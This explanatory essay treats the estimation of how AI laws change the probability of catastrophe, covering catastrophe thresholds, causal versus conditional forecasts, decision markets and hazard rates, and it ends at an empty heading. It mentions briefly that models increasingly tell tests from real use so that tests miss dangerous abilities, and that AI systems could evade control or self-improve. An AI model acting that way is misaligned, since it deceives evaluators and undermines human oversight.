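# Estimating how AI policies change the probability of catastrophe

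## What it means to say a policy lowers the risk

Governments have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly because of disasters that have not happened, such as an epidemic started with a model's help or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Supporters of a law, treaty or technical standard often say it would make such a disaster less likely, and some analysts try to estimate by how much. To take an invented example, they might say that a law would cut the risk from 10% to 8%.

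Before anyone can say whether a law would reduce a 10% probability of catastrophe, they have to specify which events count as the catastrophe and the date by which those events would have to occur (the horizon). They also have to say what a probability of 10% means for an event with no record of past cases, and describe the future without the law to which that 10% applies. Two people can agree about everything the law would do and still give different probabilities because they have specified these details differently.

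### What counts as a catastrophe

Published thresholds for catastrophe vary widely. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. The figure of 50 is a drafting choice, since an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives more than 100 people and a later one gives more than 50.

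Surveys use higher thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the event is a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about harm on the scale of 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to intangible things such as democratic norms. Ezra Karger, who helped organise a forecasting tournament on such risks, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it counted a catastrophe only if at least 10% of the world's population died within five years, and asked about extinction separately. Ten percent of today's population is roughly 800 million people, about 16 million times the Californian figure.

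Estimates are also hard to compare when a threshold mixes kinds of harm. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a financial loss above $100 billion would qualify even if no one died. They concede that their markers may not be equivalent, and that an authoritarian takeover of the world might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. So two experts who both give "a 10% chance of catastrophe" may have very different outcomes in mind, such as a very expensive accident and mass death.

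Existential catastrophe is a separate idea, and a death toll does not settle whether one has occurred. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the definitions and finds that most of the current literature defines it as a loss of potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves argues that extinction alone would be too narrow a test, because a war might leave survivors permanently at subsistence level, or a dictatorship might take permanent control of the world, and either could be about as bad as extinction.

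"Potential" is also ambiguous. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. If potential means the best future that remains possible, none has been lost, because the dictatorship could still be overthrown. She therefore leans towards defining potential as expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of that total. She suggests 90%, and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. This definition requires a value judgement, so people who agree on what happened can disagree on whether it was an existential catastrophe.

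Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use three more concrete endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without an initial disaster, as institutions hand over decisions that they can no longer take back.

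Catastrophes less severe than these have no standard term with a fixed meaning. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, notes that even "global catastrophic risk" lacks a single crisp definition. Before comparing two figures for "the risk from AI", a reader has to check what threshold of harm each one uses.

### What a probability of 10% means

Some probabilities are frequencies. An insurer knows what share of drivers had an accident last year and expects a similar share this year. Others are degrees of belief, which measure how confident a person is. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% would consider it fair to bet $1 against $9 that it will happen. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five concepts of probability, with examples ranging from subjective ones, such as the likelihood that one football team beats another, to the physical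 chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. Philosophers do not have to choose just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the rival interpretations may be analyses of several different concepts.

Figures for AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. Saeri and colleagues attach a note to theirs: the percentages summarise what the panel believed and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. (A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the events she gives 10%, about one in ten happens.)

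That leaves open whose belief is meant and how well founded it must be. Greaves separates a person's actual confidence, which may be irrational, from evidential probability, which is roughly the confidence that the available evidence would justify. She also considers objective chances above the level of physics. President Kennedy seems to have had this kind of chance in mind when he put the odds of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even".

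An analyst might say that a law lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If she is reporting her own confidence, the claim is true as long as she is sincere. If she means evidential probability, the probability that the evidence supports, she can be wrong, and others can point to evidence she has overlooked or misjudged. Policy debate needs the evidential reading, or something close to it, because legislators have little use for a number that nobody could dispute. The claim must also mean that the law itself causes the reduction. Her confidence could fall simply because the law's passage suggests that governments take the danger seriously. For this reason, a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of catastrophe in futures where the law passes, need not equal the law's effect.

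### The policies, and who wants the numbers

Disclosure duties are among the mildest measures under discussion. Under the Californian law, as AGORA reproduces it, developers whose models used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. None of these duties forbids a dangerous model outright. Any effect they have on the probability of catastrophe comes mostly from the care developers take when others are watching, and from what officials and the public do with the information.

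Testing models before release acts on the risk at an earlier stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

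Access controls restrict who can use a capability or obtain the materials needed to exploit it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about three: a requirement that developers keep the weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) of their most advanced models proprietary, safeguards against "jailbreaks" that get a model to answer forbidden requests, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA, rather than on AI companies, to screen customers and orders. The most restrictive proposals are limits on the computing power a developer may use for training, and an international slowdown, in which states would agree to temporarily hold back the most advanced AI development.

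These measures address different harms through different people, so "the effect of AI regulation" is too broad to estimate well. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI's primer for policymakers, advises them to identify precisely the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. An estimate must be equally specific about the rule, whom it applies to, and the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

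Legislators want such estimates because they must weigh a rule's burdens against its protection. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) offers them and their staff a tool for comparing proposals by explicit criteria. Regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office must spread limited resources over many kinds of risk, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which adds that governance cannot rest on probabilistic assessment alone when the probabilities are indeterminate and precedents are few. Funders of policy work want to know how much risk reduction their money buys. *AI & Policy 1/3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better government institutions would probably help with the arrival of transformative AI, and asks for a quantitative estimate of cost-effectiveness but does not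 supply one.

### Why the usual comparison is unavailable

Evaluators of ordinary policies compare places or periods with and without a rule. Suppose a state lowers its speed limit and road deaths fall from 500 a year to 400. In the state next door, which kept its old limit, deaths fall from 500 to 475, perhaps because cars have become safer. The evaluator assumes that deaths in the first state would also have fallen by 25 without the new limit, and credits the limit with the other 75. The method works because road deaths are frequent and occur separately in each state, and because one state's speed limit hardly affects driving in the other.

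The effect of a rule on the risk of a worldwide catastrophe cannot be measured by comparing a country that has the rule with a neighbour that doesn't, because an epidemic that begins in one can kill people in the other. Comparing the periods before and after a law doesn't help either, because no AI catastrophe on the scale considered in the forecasting tournament has happened so far.

Observing whether a catastrophe happens would reveal little about whether the hypothetical law works. If the law works as its supporters say, the chance of reaching the end of the period without a catastrophe is 92%. If it does nothing, the chance is 90%. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the law works should be about 50.5% confident after a period without a catastrophe, and about 44% confident if one occurs.

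Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. For the worst outcomes, conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled experiment. They add that no one can observe that a loss is permanent either, because a society that has not recovered after some years might still recover.

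How badly ordinary evaluation fails depends on the threshold for catastrophe. Incidents that injure 50 people might become common enough to count, and the Californian law requires annual public summaries of reported incidents from 2027. Researchers can also measure intermediate outcomes, such as how often a monitor detects dangerous behaviour in time. Using either to estimate the probability of a million deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents the small events also prevents the large ones. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI regulation because the costs and benefits are uncertain and the stakes may be close to existential.

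### The baseline and the size of a reduction

Analysts cannot observe the same world both with and without a policy, so they compare the policy with a baseline, which is a description of the future without it. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), a consultancy report published by the UK government, compares a baseline with two hypothetical options, a central regulator for AI and changes to the rules of existing sector regulators. Saeri and colleagues call their baseline "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their present practices and add no further measures specific to AI.

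The baseline is what would happen over the same period without the policy, including any precautions people would take without being required to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk over the next decade would be 5% with today's models, but that more capable models would raise it to 10% if no law passed. A law that held it to 8% would have lowered the risk by two percentage points, even though the risk rose after the law took effect. The Californian legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The effect of a duty to publish is therefore limited to publication by developers who would not have published or would have stopped, and any improvements from making the content compulsory.

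The policy effect is the probability of catastrophe if the policy is put in place, minus the probability if it is not, with everything before the decision held the same. For the invented law, that is 8% − 10%, or −2 percentage points. This is an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points and a relative reduction of 20%, because 2 is a fifth of 10. An analyst who put the baseline at 1% could accept the same relative reduction and get an absolute reduction of only 0.2 percentage points, a tenth as large. Advocates and critics can therefore accurately describe the same law as reducing the risk by "a fifth" or by "a fraction of a point".

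A reduction in one kind of catastrophe also does not carry over unchanged to another. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into a part that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose the catastrophe in the invented claim is of this kind, and take invented values of 90% for Q and 1% for the last term. Without the law, the existential probability is 10% × 0.1 + 1%, or 2%. With the law, if Q stays the same, it is 8% × 0.1 + 1%, or 1.8%. The law lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 20% but the existential probability by only 10%, because it does nothing about gradual disempowerment.

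But Q may change. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a measure can mainly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered. If the law averts only catastrophes of that kind, Q falls to 87.5% among the remaining catastrophes, and the existential probability is still 2%.

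## Why a forecast given a policy is not the policy's effect

Analysts can ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if a law passes, and how likely it is if the law fails. The difference between the two answers can differ from the law's effect, because laws do not pass at random. Governments often legislate because something has alarmed them, so the futures in which a law passes may have been more dangerous to begin with. Forecasters may then give a higher probability of catastrophe if the law passes, even when the law itself reduces the risk.

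### Observing a law and imposing one

Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses this example to explain a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(rain | low reading) is the probability of rain when someone observes a low reading. P(rain | do(low reading)) is the probability of rain when someone sets the reading low, which is no higher than it was before they moved the needle.

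Write C for the catastrophe. The policy effect is

P(C | do(law)) − P(C | do(no law)),

whereas two conditional forecasts give

P(C | law) − P(C | no law).

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) describes an intervention as breaking the causal links that lead into a variable and leaving all other mechanisms alone. Under do(law), the law takes effect whatever the public mood, the lobbying or the recent accidents, and its consequences then follow as they normally would. The difference between the risk forecast with the law and the risk forecast without it may not equal the law's effect when a third factor, called a common cause or confounder, affects both the law's chance of passing and the risk.

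An invented example shows how far apart they can be. The world is either alarming, with probability 20%, or calm, with probability 80%. A law passes with probability 0.8 in the alarming world and 0.1 in the calm one. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 20% in the alarming world and 2% in the calm one, and the law halves it in both. Out of 10,000 such futures, one would expect these numbers:

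| World | Law | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | passes | 1,600 | 10% | 160 |
| Alarming | fails | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Calm | passes | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Calm | fails | 7,200 | 2% | 144 |

Of 10,000 futures, the law passes in 2,400, and 168 of those end in catastrophe, so P(C | law) is 7.0%. It does not pass in the other 7,600, and 224 of those end in catastrophe, so P(C | no law) is 2.9%. A legislator who subtracts the second probability from the first concludes that the law adds about 4 percentage points of risk.

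If the law is imposed in all 10,000 futures, catastrophe occurs in 200 of the 2,000 alarming futures and 80 of the 8,000 calm ones, so P(C | do(law)) is 2.8%. If the law is blocked in all of them, catastrophe occurs in 400 of the alarming futures and 160 of the calm ones, so P(C | do(no law)) is 5.6%. The policy effect is −2.8 percentage points, a relative reduction of 50%.

Both calculations use the same risks within each world and differ only in how they weight the worlds:

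P(C | law) = 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 1% = 7.0%

P(C | do(law)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

Learning that the law has passed raises the probability of the alarming world from 20% to two thirds, but imposing the law leaves it at 20%. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result that conditioning on a variable changes the probabilities assigned to the common cause, while intervening on the variable cuts the link from that cause to it.

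If a forecaster answers 7.0% and 2.9%, both answers are right for the questions she heard, but it is a mistake to read the difference between them as the policy's effect.

The error can also make a law look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all possible governments are cautious. A cautious government passes a certain law with probability 0.8 and an incautious one with probability 0.2. The risk is 2% under a cautious government and 10% under an incautious one. The difference comes from other things they do, and the law has no effect. The conditional forecasts are then 3.6% with the law and 8.4% without it, so the law appears to cut the risk by more than half.

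Forecasters can remove the distortion by giving separate forecasts for each world and then weighting each world by how probable it was before the decision. In the first example, they would report a 10% risk with the law and 20% without it in the alarming world, and 1% and 2% in the calm one, so readers could see that the law halves the risk. But forecasters have to think of every important common cause, and there may be many, such as how capable the models are, how well companies cooperate and how much governments trust one another.

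Similar caution applies to forecasts conditional on something other than a law. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A treaty that slowed progress would not necessarily lower the probability by those 8 percentage points.

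### A workshop on AI policies

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published conditional forecasts of this kind for real proposals. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day meeting of about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked the experts which developments would push the world towards each, and wrote questions about those developments and the policies that might affect them. Some questions were about the probability of a policy given an event such as a serious accident, and others were about the probability of a dangerous development given a policy. On average five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

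In one set of questions, participants estimated the probability that software agents built on language models would undergo a form of recursive self-improvement, in which an agent improves the code wrapped around its model, becomes better at improving that code, and repeats the process. They put this at 90% if no rule restricted models' access to their own programming interfaces (APIs), and at 67% if such a rule existed. Aldred treats the 23-point difference as an effect of the rule, and infers that raising the chance of the rule is potentially a high-impact intervention for anyone worried about self-improving agents.

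Some of the workshop's other figures give reason to doubt that. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of existing by 2027. They gave a 5% chance to having both those restrictions and export controls, which would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a set level of power. So export controls are also present in about five of every seven futures with API restrictions. Given both policies, the forecast for self-improvement was 60%. For the average over all seven futures to be 67%, the two with API restrictions alone must average about 85%:

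(5 × 60% + 2 × 84.5%) / 7 = 67%

On this reading, API restrictions by themselves are associated with a fall from 90% to about 85%, and most of the 23 points come from futures that also have export controls. The 85% is too unreliable to quote as a forecast, because the calculation treats medians from small groups as one consistent set of probabilities, and changing the 5% or the 7% by one point would shift the result substantially. Still, the calculation shows that a second policy that tends to pass alongside the first can account for much of the change in a conditional forecast.

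The workshop also produced direct evidence that alarm drives policy. Participants put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and 10% otherwise. They defined this as a disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official, such as a head of state or foreign minister, of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. By these figures, learning that compute limits had passed would triple the odds that a disaster had already happened. If API restrictions also tend to follow disasters, the futures that have them are more dangerous than average, and the 23 points understate the rule's effect. The figure overstates the effect if cautious governments adopt the restrictions along with other precautions. Some participants may have ignored these associations and pictured the rule being added to an otherwise unchanged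 world, in which case their answers did estimate its effect. Which of these interpretations is right cannot be determined from the published medians.

Self-improvement is also only an intermediate outcome. The participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030, but Aldred doesn't report their estimate of that chance given any particular policy. Aldred says the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". The forecasts are most useful for identifying policies that a few informed people associated with safer futures, so that someone might then study the effects of those policies.

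### Betting on both branches

A market could replace those five or six answers with prices set by anyone willing to risk money. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 4 cents suggests a probability of about 4%. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which extend the idea to choices. Before voting on a law, legislators would compare prices from two markets on the same event. Bets in the first would be refunded unless the law passes, and bets in the second would be refunded unless it fails.

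Hanson would even replace part of government with such markets, a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs*, Hanson (2007) argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they fail to gather information that somebody has. Speculative markets gather it well because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it, while people who overrate their knowledge lose money. Hanson cites comparisons in which betting markets came closer than major polls to the results of American presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight.

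That record comes from markets whose traders only had to predict an outcome. Comparing two courses of action is harder, because bets on the rejected one never settle. In the invented example with the alarming and calm worlds, contracts that pay $1 on a catastrophe would trade at 7.0 cents in the market for futures with the law and 2.9 cents in the market for futures without it. A trader who knew that the law halves the risk, and so offered to buy and sell at 2.8 cents in the first market and 5.6 cents in the second, would lose money in both. Policymakers who chose the option with the lower price would reject the law, even though both prices were accurate.

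Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates this objection with an American no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would expect more nuclear risk if the president declared one, partly because of the zone itself and partly because declaring it would suggest that the president was inclined to take other dangerous steps. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an earlier example in which the forecast probability of a nuclear attack is 1/3 under one president and 1/4 under another, although the choice between them does not affect the risk.

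Dynomight argues that the problem can remain even if officials promise to follow the prices, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin is flipped and lands heads. Only the coin with the higher-priced contract is flipped, and buyers of the other contract get a refund. Coin A is the better choice. But a trader might pay 80 cents for a contract on B if she expects other traders to find out which kind of coin it is. If it always lands heads, they will bid the price up, the coin will be flipped and she will make 20 cents. If it always lands tails, the price will drop and she will get her money back. So B's contract is worth more to her than A's, even though she thinks B is less likely to land heads. A user of Manifold, a play-money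 betting site, ran this market, and the price of B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article also calls the set-up artificial, because it fixes the odds exactly and reveals which kind of coin B is before the market closes.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices mislead in this case, and says the problem arises because new information influences the decision after traders have set prices. He proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade, announcing exactly when the decision will come, and, if the date is uncertain, opening a new market before each possible date with "wait" as one of the options. These remedies would work in the invented example. If traders knew that the world was alarming, the two prices would be 10 and 20 cents, and if they knew that it was calm, the prices would be 1 and 2 cents, so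 either pair would show that the law halves the risk.

The remedies depend on traders knowing whatever legislators will know when they vote. An AI bill can take months to pass, and in that time legislators may receive classified briefings or learn of incidents that companies have reported in confidence. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a bias would remain even if prices alone decided whether a policy was approved, because approval reveals what other traders believe. In its example, a bailout might help avert a financial crisis, but its approval would suggest that well-informed people expect a crash, so traders would lower their forecasts of how things will go if it is approved. Approval of a law against AI catastrophe would likewise suggest that well-informed people think the danger is high. Hanson thinks that selection seldom reverses the ranking of two options.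 However often it does so across all decisions, laws that governments pass in response to danger are among the most likely cases.

### Letting a lottery decide

If a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect, the law is equally likely in the alarming world and the calm one. This removes the selection problem, so P(C | law) equals P(C | do(law)).

Random choice also removes an incentive for forecasters to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. She can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. She can therefore profit by pushing the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

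Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reliably reward honest predictions only if the decision maker keeps some chance of taking every available action, even those that look bad. The decision maker uses the final predictions to assign each action a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and divides the experts' scores by the probability of the action picked. If an action has probability d and a prediction about it earns a score of s, the expert expects d × (s/d) = s from it. Her expected score doesn't depend on d, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice.

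The same division corrects the figures in the invented example. To get the causal figures, we divide the catastrophes in each row of the table by the probability of that decision in that world. With the law, 160/0.8 + 8/0.1 = 280, or 2.8% of 10,000. Without it, 80/0.2 + 144/0.9 = 560, or 5.6%. But the calculation requires the 0.8 and the 0.1, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real legislature, so the decision maker has to use a lottery with known odds.

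If an action has only a 1% chance of being chosen, payouts for forecasts about it must be a hundred times the normal size. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), in a summary of later theory, cites a result that without such randomising, experts can be given reason to report truthfully only how good the recommended action would be. Estimating a policy's effect also requires a truthful forecast of what would happen under the alternative.

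*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes randomizing only a small share of decisions. In 99.9% of cases the market cancels all bets, and the decision makers use the prices as they like. In the remaining 0.1% they choose at random and the bets settle. Traders then have reason to forecast only what would follow a random choice. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that a company could push prices towards the decision it wanted at little risk, since its bets would almost never settle. Making the stakes a thousand times larger is the proposed defence, because manipulators would then risk as much on average as they would in an ordinary market. That works if honest traders can raise the money to bet against them, but commenters on the proposal doubt that honest traders would tie up so much capital in markets that nearly always cancel.

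Hanson prefers to randomise only by rejecting changes. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests that such a system randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted, because dropping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. In the invented example, random rejection would strike down the law in 120 of the 2,400 futures where it would otherwise pass. If traders bet on all futures without the law, the forecast rises only from 2.9% to 3.1%. If they bet only on the 120 futures where the law was randomly rejected, the forecast is 14%, against 7% where the law stands. This second comparison is causal and correctly shows that the law halves the risk, but only in futures where the legislature wants the law. That may be all that a legislature about to vote for it needs to know.

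A parliament seems unlikely to let a lottery decide a major AI law. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible behavior" for the manager in their example to hire a slower developer by lot. If the lottery went against their judgment, legislators would have to strike down a law they believed would prevent mass deaths, or impose one they believed useless. For a treaty, every state whose decision mattered would have to accept the lottery. Traders might wait many years for their money, and after the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to collect it. Platforms may also refuse to host such bets. Within hours, and after close to $1 million of trading, Polymarket, a large prediction market, removed a bet on the detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

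Lotteries suit smaller decisions better than whole laws. A regulator could choose at random which developers to inspect first, then compare their incidents with those of developers still waiting. This would measure the effect of inspection on an intermediate outcome. For a whole law, survey organisers can at least ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery had imposed it. That is the right question for estimating the law's effect, though no one can score the answers.

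### What "no law" stands for

Even with a perfect lottery, the law's estimated effect would depend on the alternative it is compared with. If a bill fails, the government may do nothing, pass a weaker bill, or wait until an accident and then pass a much harsher one. Each is a different baseline. Suppose the law in the invented example holds the risk at 2.8%, and passing it would prevent both the weaker and harsher laws. Suppose also that the weaker law would cut the risk by a quarter, and that the harsher law would come after a fifth of the risk had passed and remove nine tenths of the rest.

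| What happens if the law fails (invented) | Risk without the law | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | −2.8 points |
| A weaker law now | 4.2% | −1.4 points |
| A harsher law later | 1.6% | +1.2 points |

The same law halves the risk, cuts it by a third, or raises it by three quarters.

The policy effect holds fixed only what comes before the decision, so do(no law) includes whatever the government would do next. If the analyst gives the three alternatives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk without the law is about 4.4% and the effect is −1.6 points. The third alternative seems to deserve some weight, because participants in the Metaculus forecasts on compute limits thought a disaster would make strict rules three times as likely. An analyst may also want to compare the law with doing nothing, for instance to judge its design, but then she has to say so.

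A forecasting question about a law's effect needs to specify the law as precisely as the alternative. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, holds that counterfactual forecasts matter more for decisions than conditional ones, but warns that they are likely to depend heavily on the details of the regulation. The paper's example of a well-specified question is conditional, and supposes that GPT-7 is released with general API access before June 1, 2028. It lists the safeguards that would be missing, such as identity checks on people who make high-risk biology queries, and asks for the probability that GPT-7 contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029.

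People leave out details such as enforcement. In the invented example, the law works equally well in both worlds, but a government that passed it reluctantly in a calm world might give the regulator few staff and little money. If the law achieved nothing in the calm world, imposing it in both worlds would cut the risk from 5.6% to 3.6%, rather than to 2.8%.

Advocates and their funders can only campaign for a law, and a campaign is a different intervention from the law. On the original assumptions, a campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points in both worlds would lower the risk by a tenth of 2.8 points, or 0.28 points. If it raised that chance only in the calm world, where the law lowers the risk by one point, it would lower the risk by 0.08 points.

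## How the time horizon changes the answer

An estimate that a law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.8 percentage points covers the risk up to a particular date. With a different date, the reduction can shrink, grow or turn into an increase. Analysts choose very different dates. The Metaculus workshop asked about mass deaths by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2100. To convert an estimate of a policy's effect from one date to another, an analyst needs to know how the risk is spread over the years in between.

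### From a yearly risk to a longer one

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative probability, P(T), is the chance that it happens at some point within T years. If the hazard is 1% in each of two years, P(2) is slightly less than 2%, because the second year's risk matters only in the 99% of futures that get through the first. The chances of getting through each year multiply, which for small hazards gives, to a close approximation,

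P(T) = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the hazard is the same every year, the formula gives these values:

| Hazard per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 99% |

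Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk when the product is small, but a large overestimate when it is not. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, not 100%. In the other direction, a total risk P over T years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard h = −ln(1 − P)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. A risk of 20% over a century is therefore the same as a constant hazard of about 0.22% a year, or a 1.1% risk in any five years.

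Nuclear analysts use this arithmetic to show that small yearly risks add up. Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, reports that 117 experts and 43 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) put the chance of a nuclear exchange that kills more than 10 million people at about 0.092% a year. He converts this to 1 in 20 by 2100, but a constant yearly risk gives nearly 7%, or about 1 in 15. If policy cut the yearly risk to 0.04%, the risk by 2100 would be about 1 in 33, as he says. That policy would reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points in its first year, but by almost 4 points over the whole period to 2100.

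The conversion assumes the analyst knows the hazard, and it can mislead if she doesn't. Suppose she thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. Her risk for the coming year is about 1%, which the table would convert to 63% for the century. The right answer is 43%, half of the 86% that follows from a hazard of 2%. Each year without a catastrophe makes a hazard of zero more likely, so the hazard she should expect falls over time even though the true hazard stays the same.

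### A rule that lapses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk of catastrophe is 1% indefinitely, and that a rule halves it while it is in force. The rule could either lapse after ten years or be permanent.

| Horizon | Risk without the rule | Risk if the rule lapses after 10 years | Risk if the rule lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 years | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
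| 75 years | 52.8% | 50.3% | 31.3% |

At ten years, the temporary and lasting versions of the rule have both cut the risk by 4.6 percentage points, or about half. At 75 years, the temporary rule has cut it by only 2.4 points, a relative reduction of less than 5%, while the lasting one has cut it by 21.5 points. The temporary rule's effect shrinks because the hazard returns to its ordinary level when the rule lapses. The rule prevents a catastrophe in 4.6% of futures during the first decade, but in almost half of those a catastrophe happens anyway over the next 65 years.

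A ten-year estimate is the same whether a rule lasts ten years or a century, while a 75-year estimate depends heavily on a guess about how long the rule will last. Although the benefit falls from 4.6 to 2.4 points, delaying a catastrophe still gives people the years in between, which a single cumulative probability doesn't count.

### Risks that recur and risks that come once

A constant hazard suits state risks, which persist as long as the world stays in a certain condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, and the Forum's page calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a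 transition risk.

AI can pose both state risks and transition risks. As long as anyone can use a model that helps to make a biological weapon, there is some chance each year that somebody will use it to make one. The first AI system capable of taking control from people is closer to a transition risk, since its developers either keep control of it or do not. A transition can also leave a state risk behind, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

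Uncertainty about when a transition will happen makes its one-time risk look like a recurring hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the transition is certain to come within ten years, is equally likely in each, and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Each year then contributes 2 percentage points to the total. An analyst who saw only the ten-year total and assumed a constant hazard would calculate a risk of 89% for the century. But the transition happens once, so if it is the only danger, the century's risk is still 20%.

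### When delay looks like prevention

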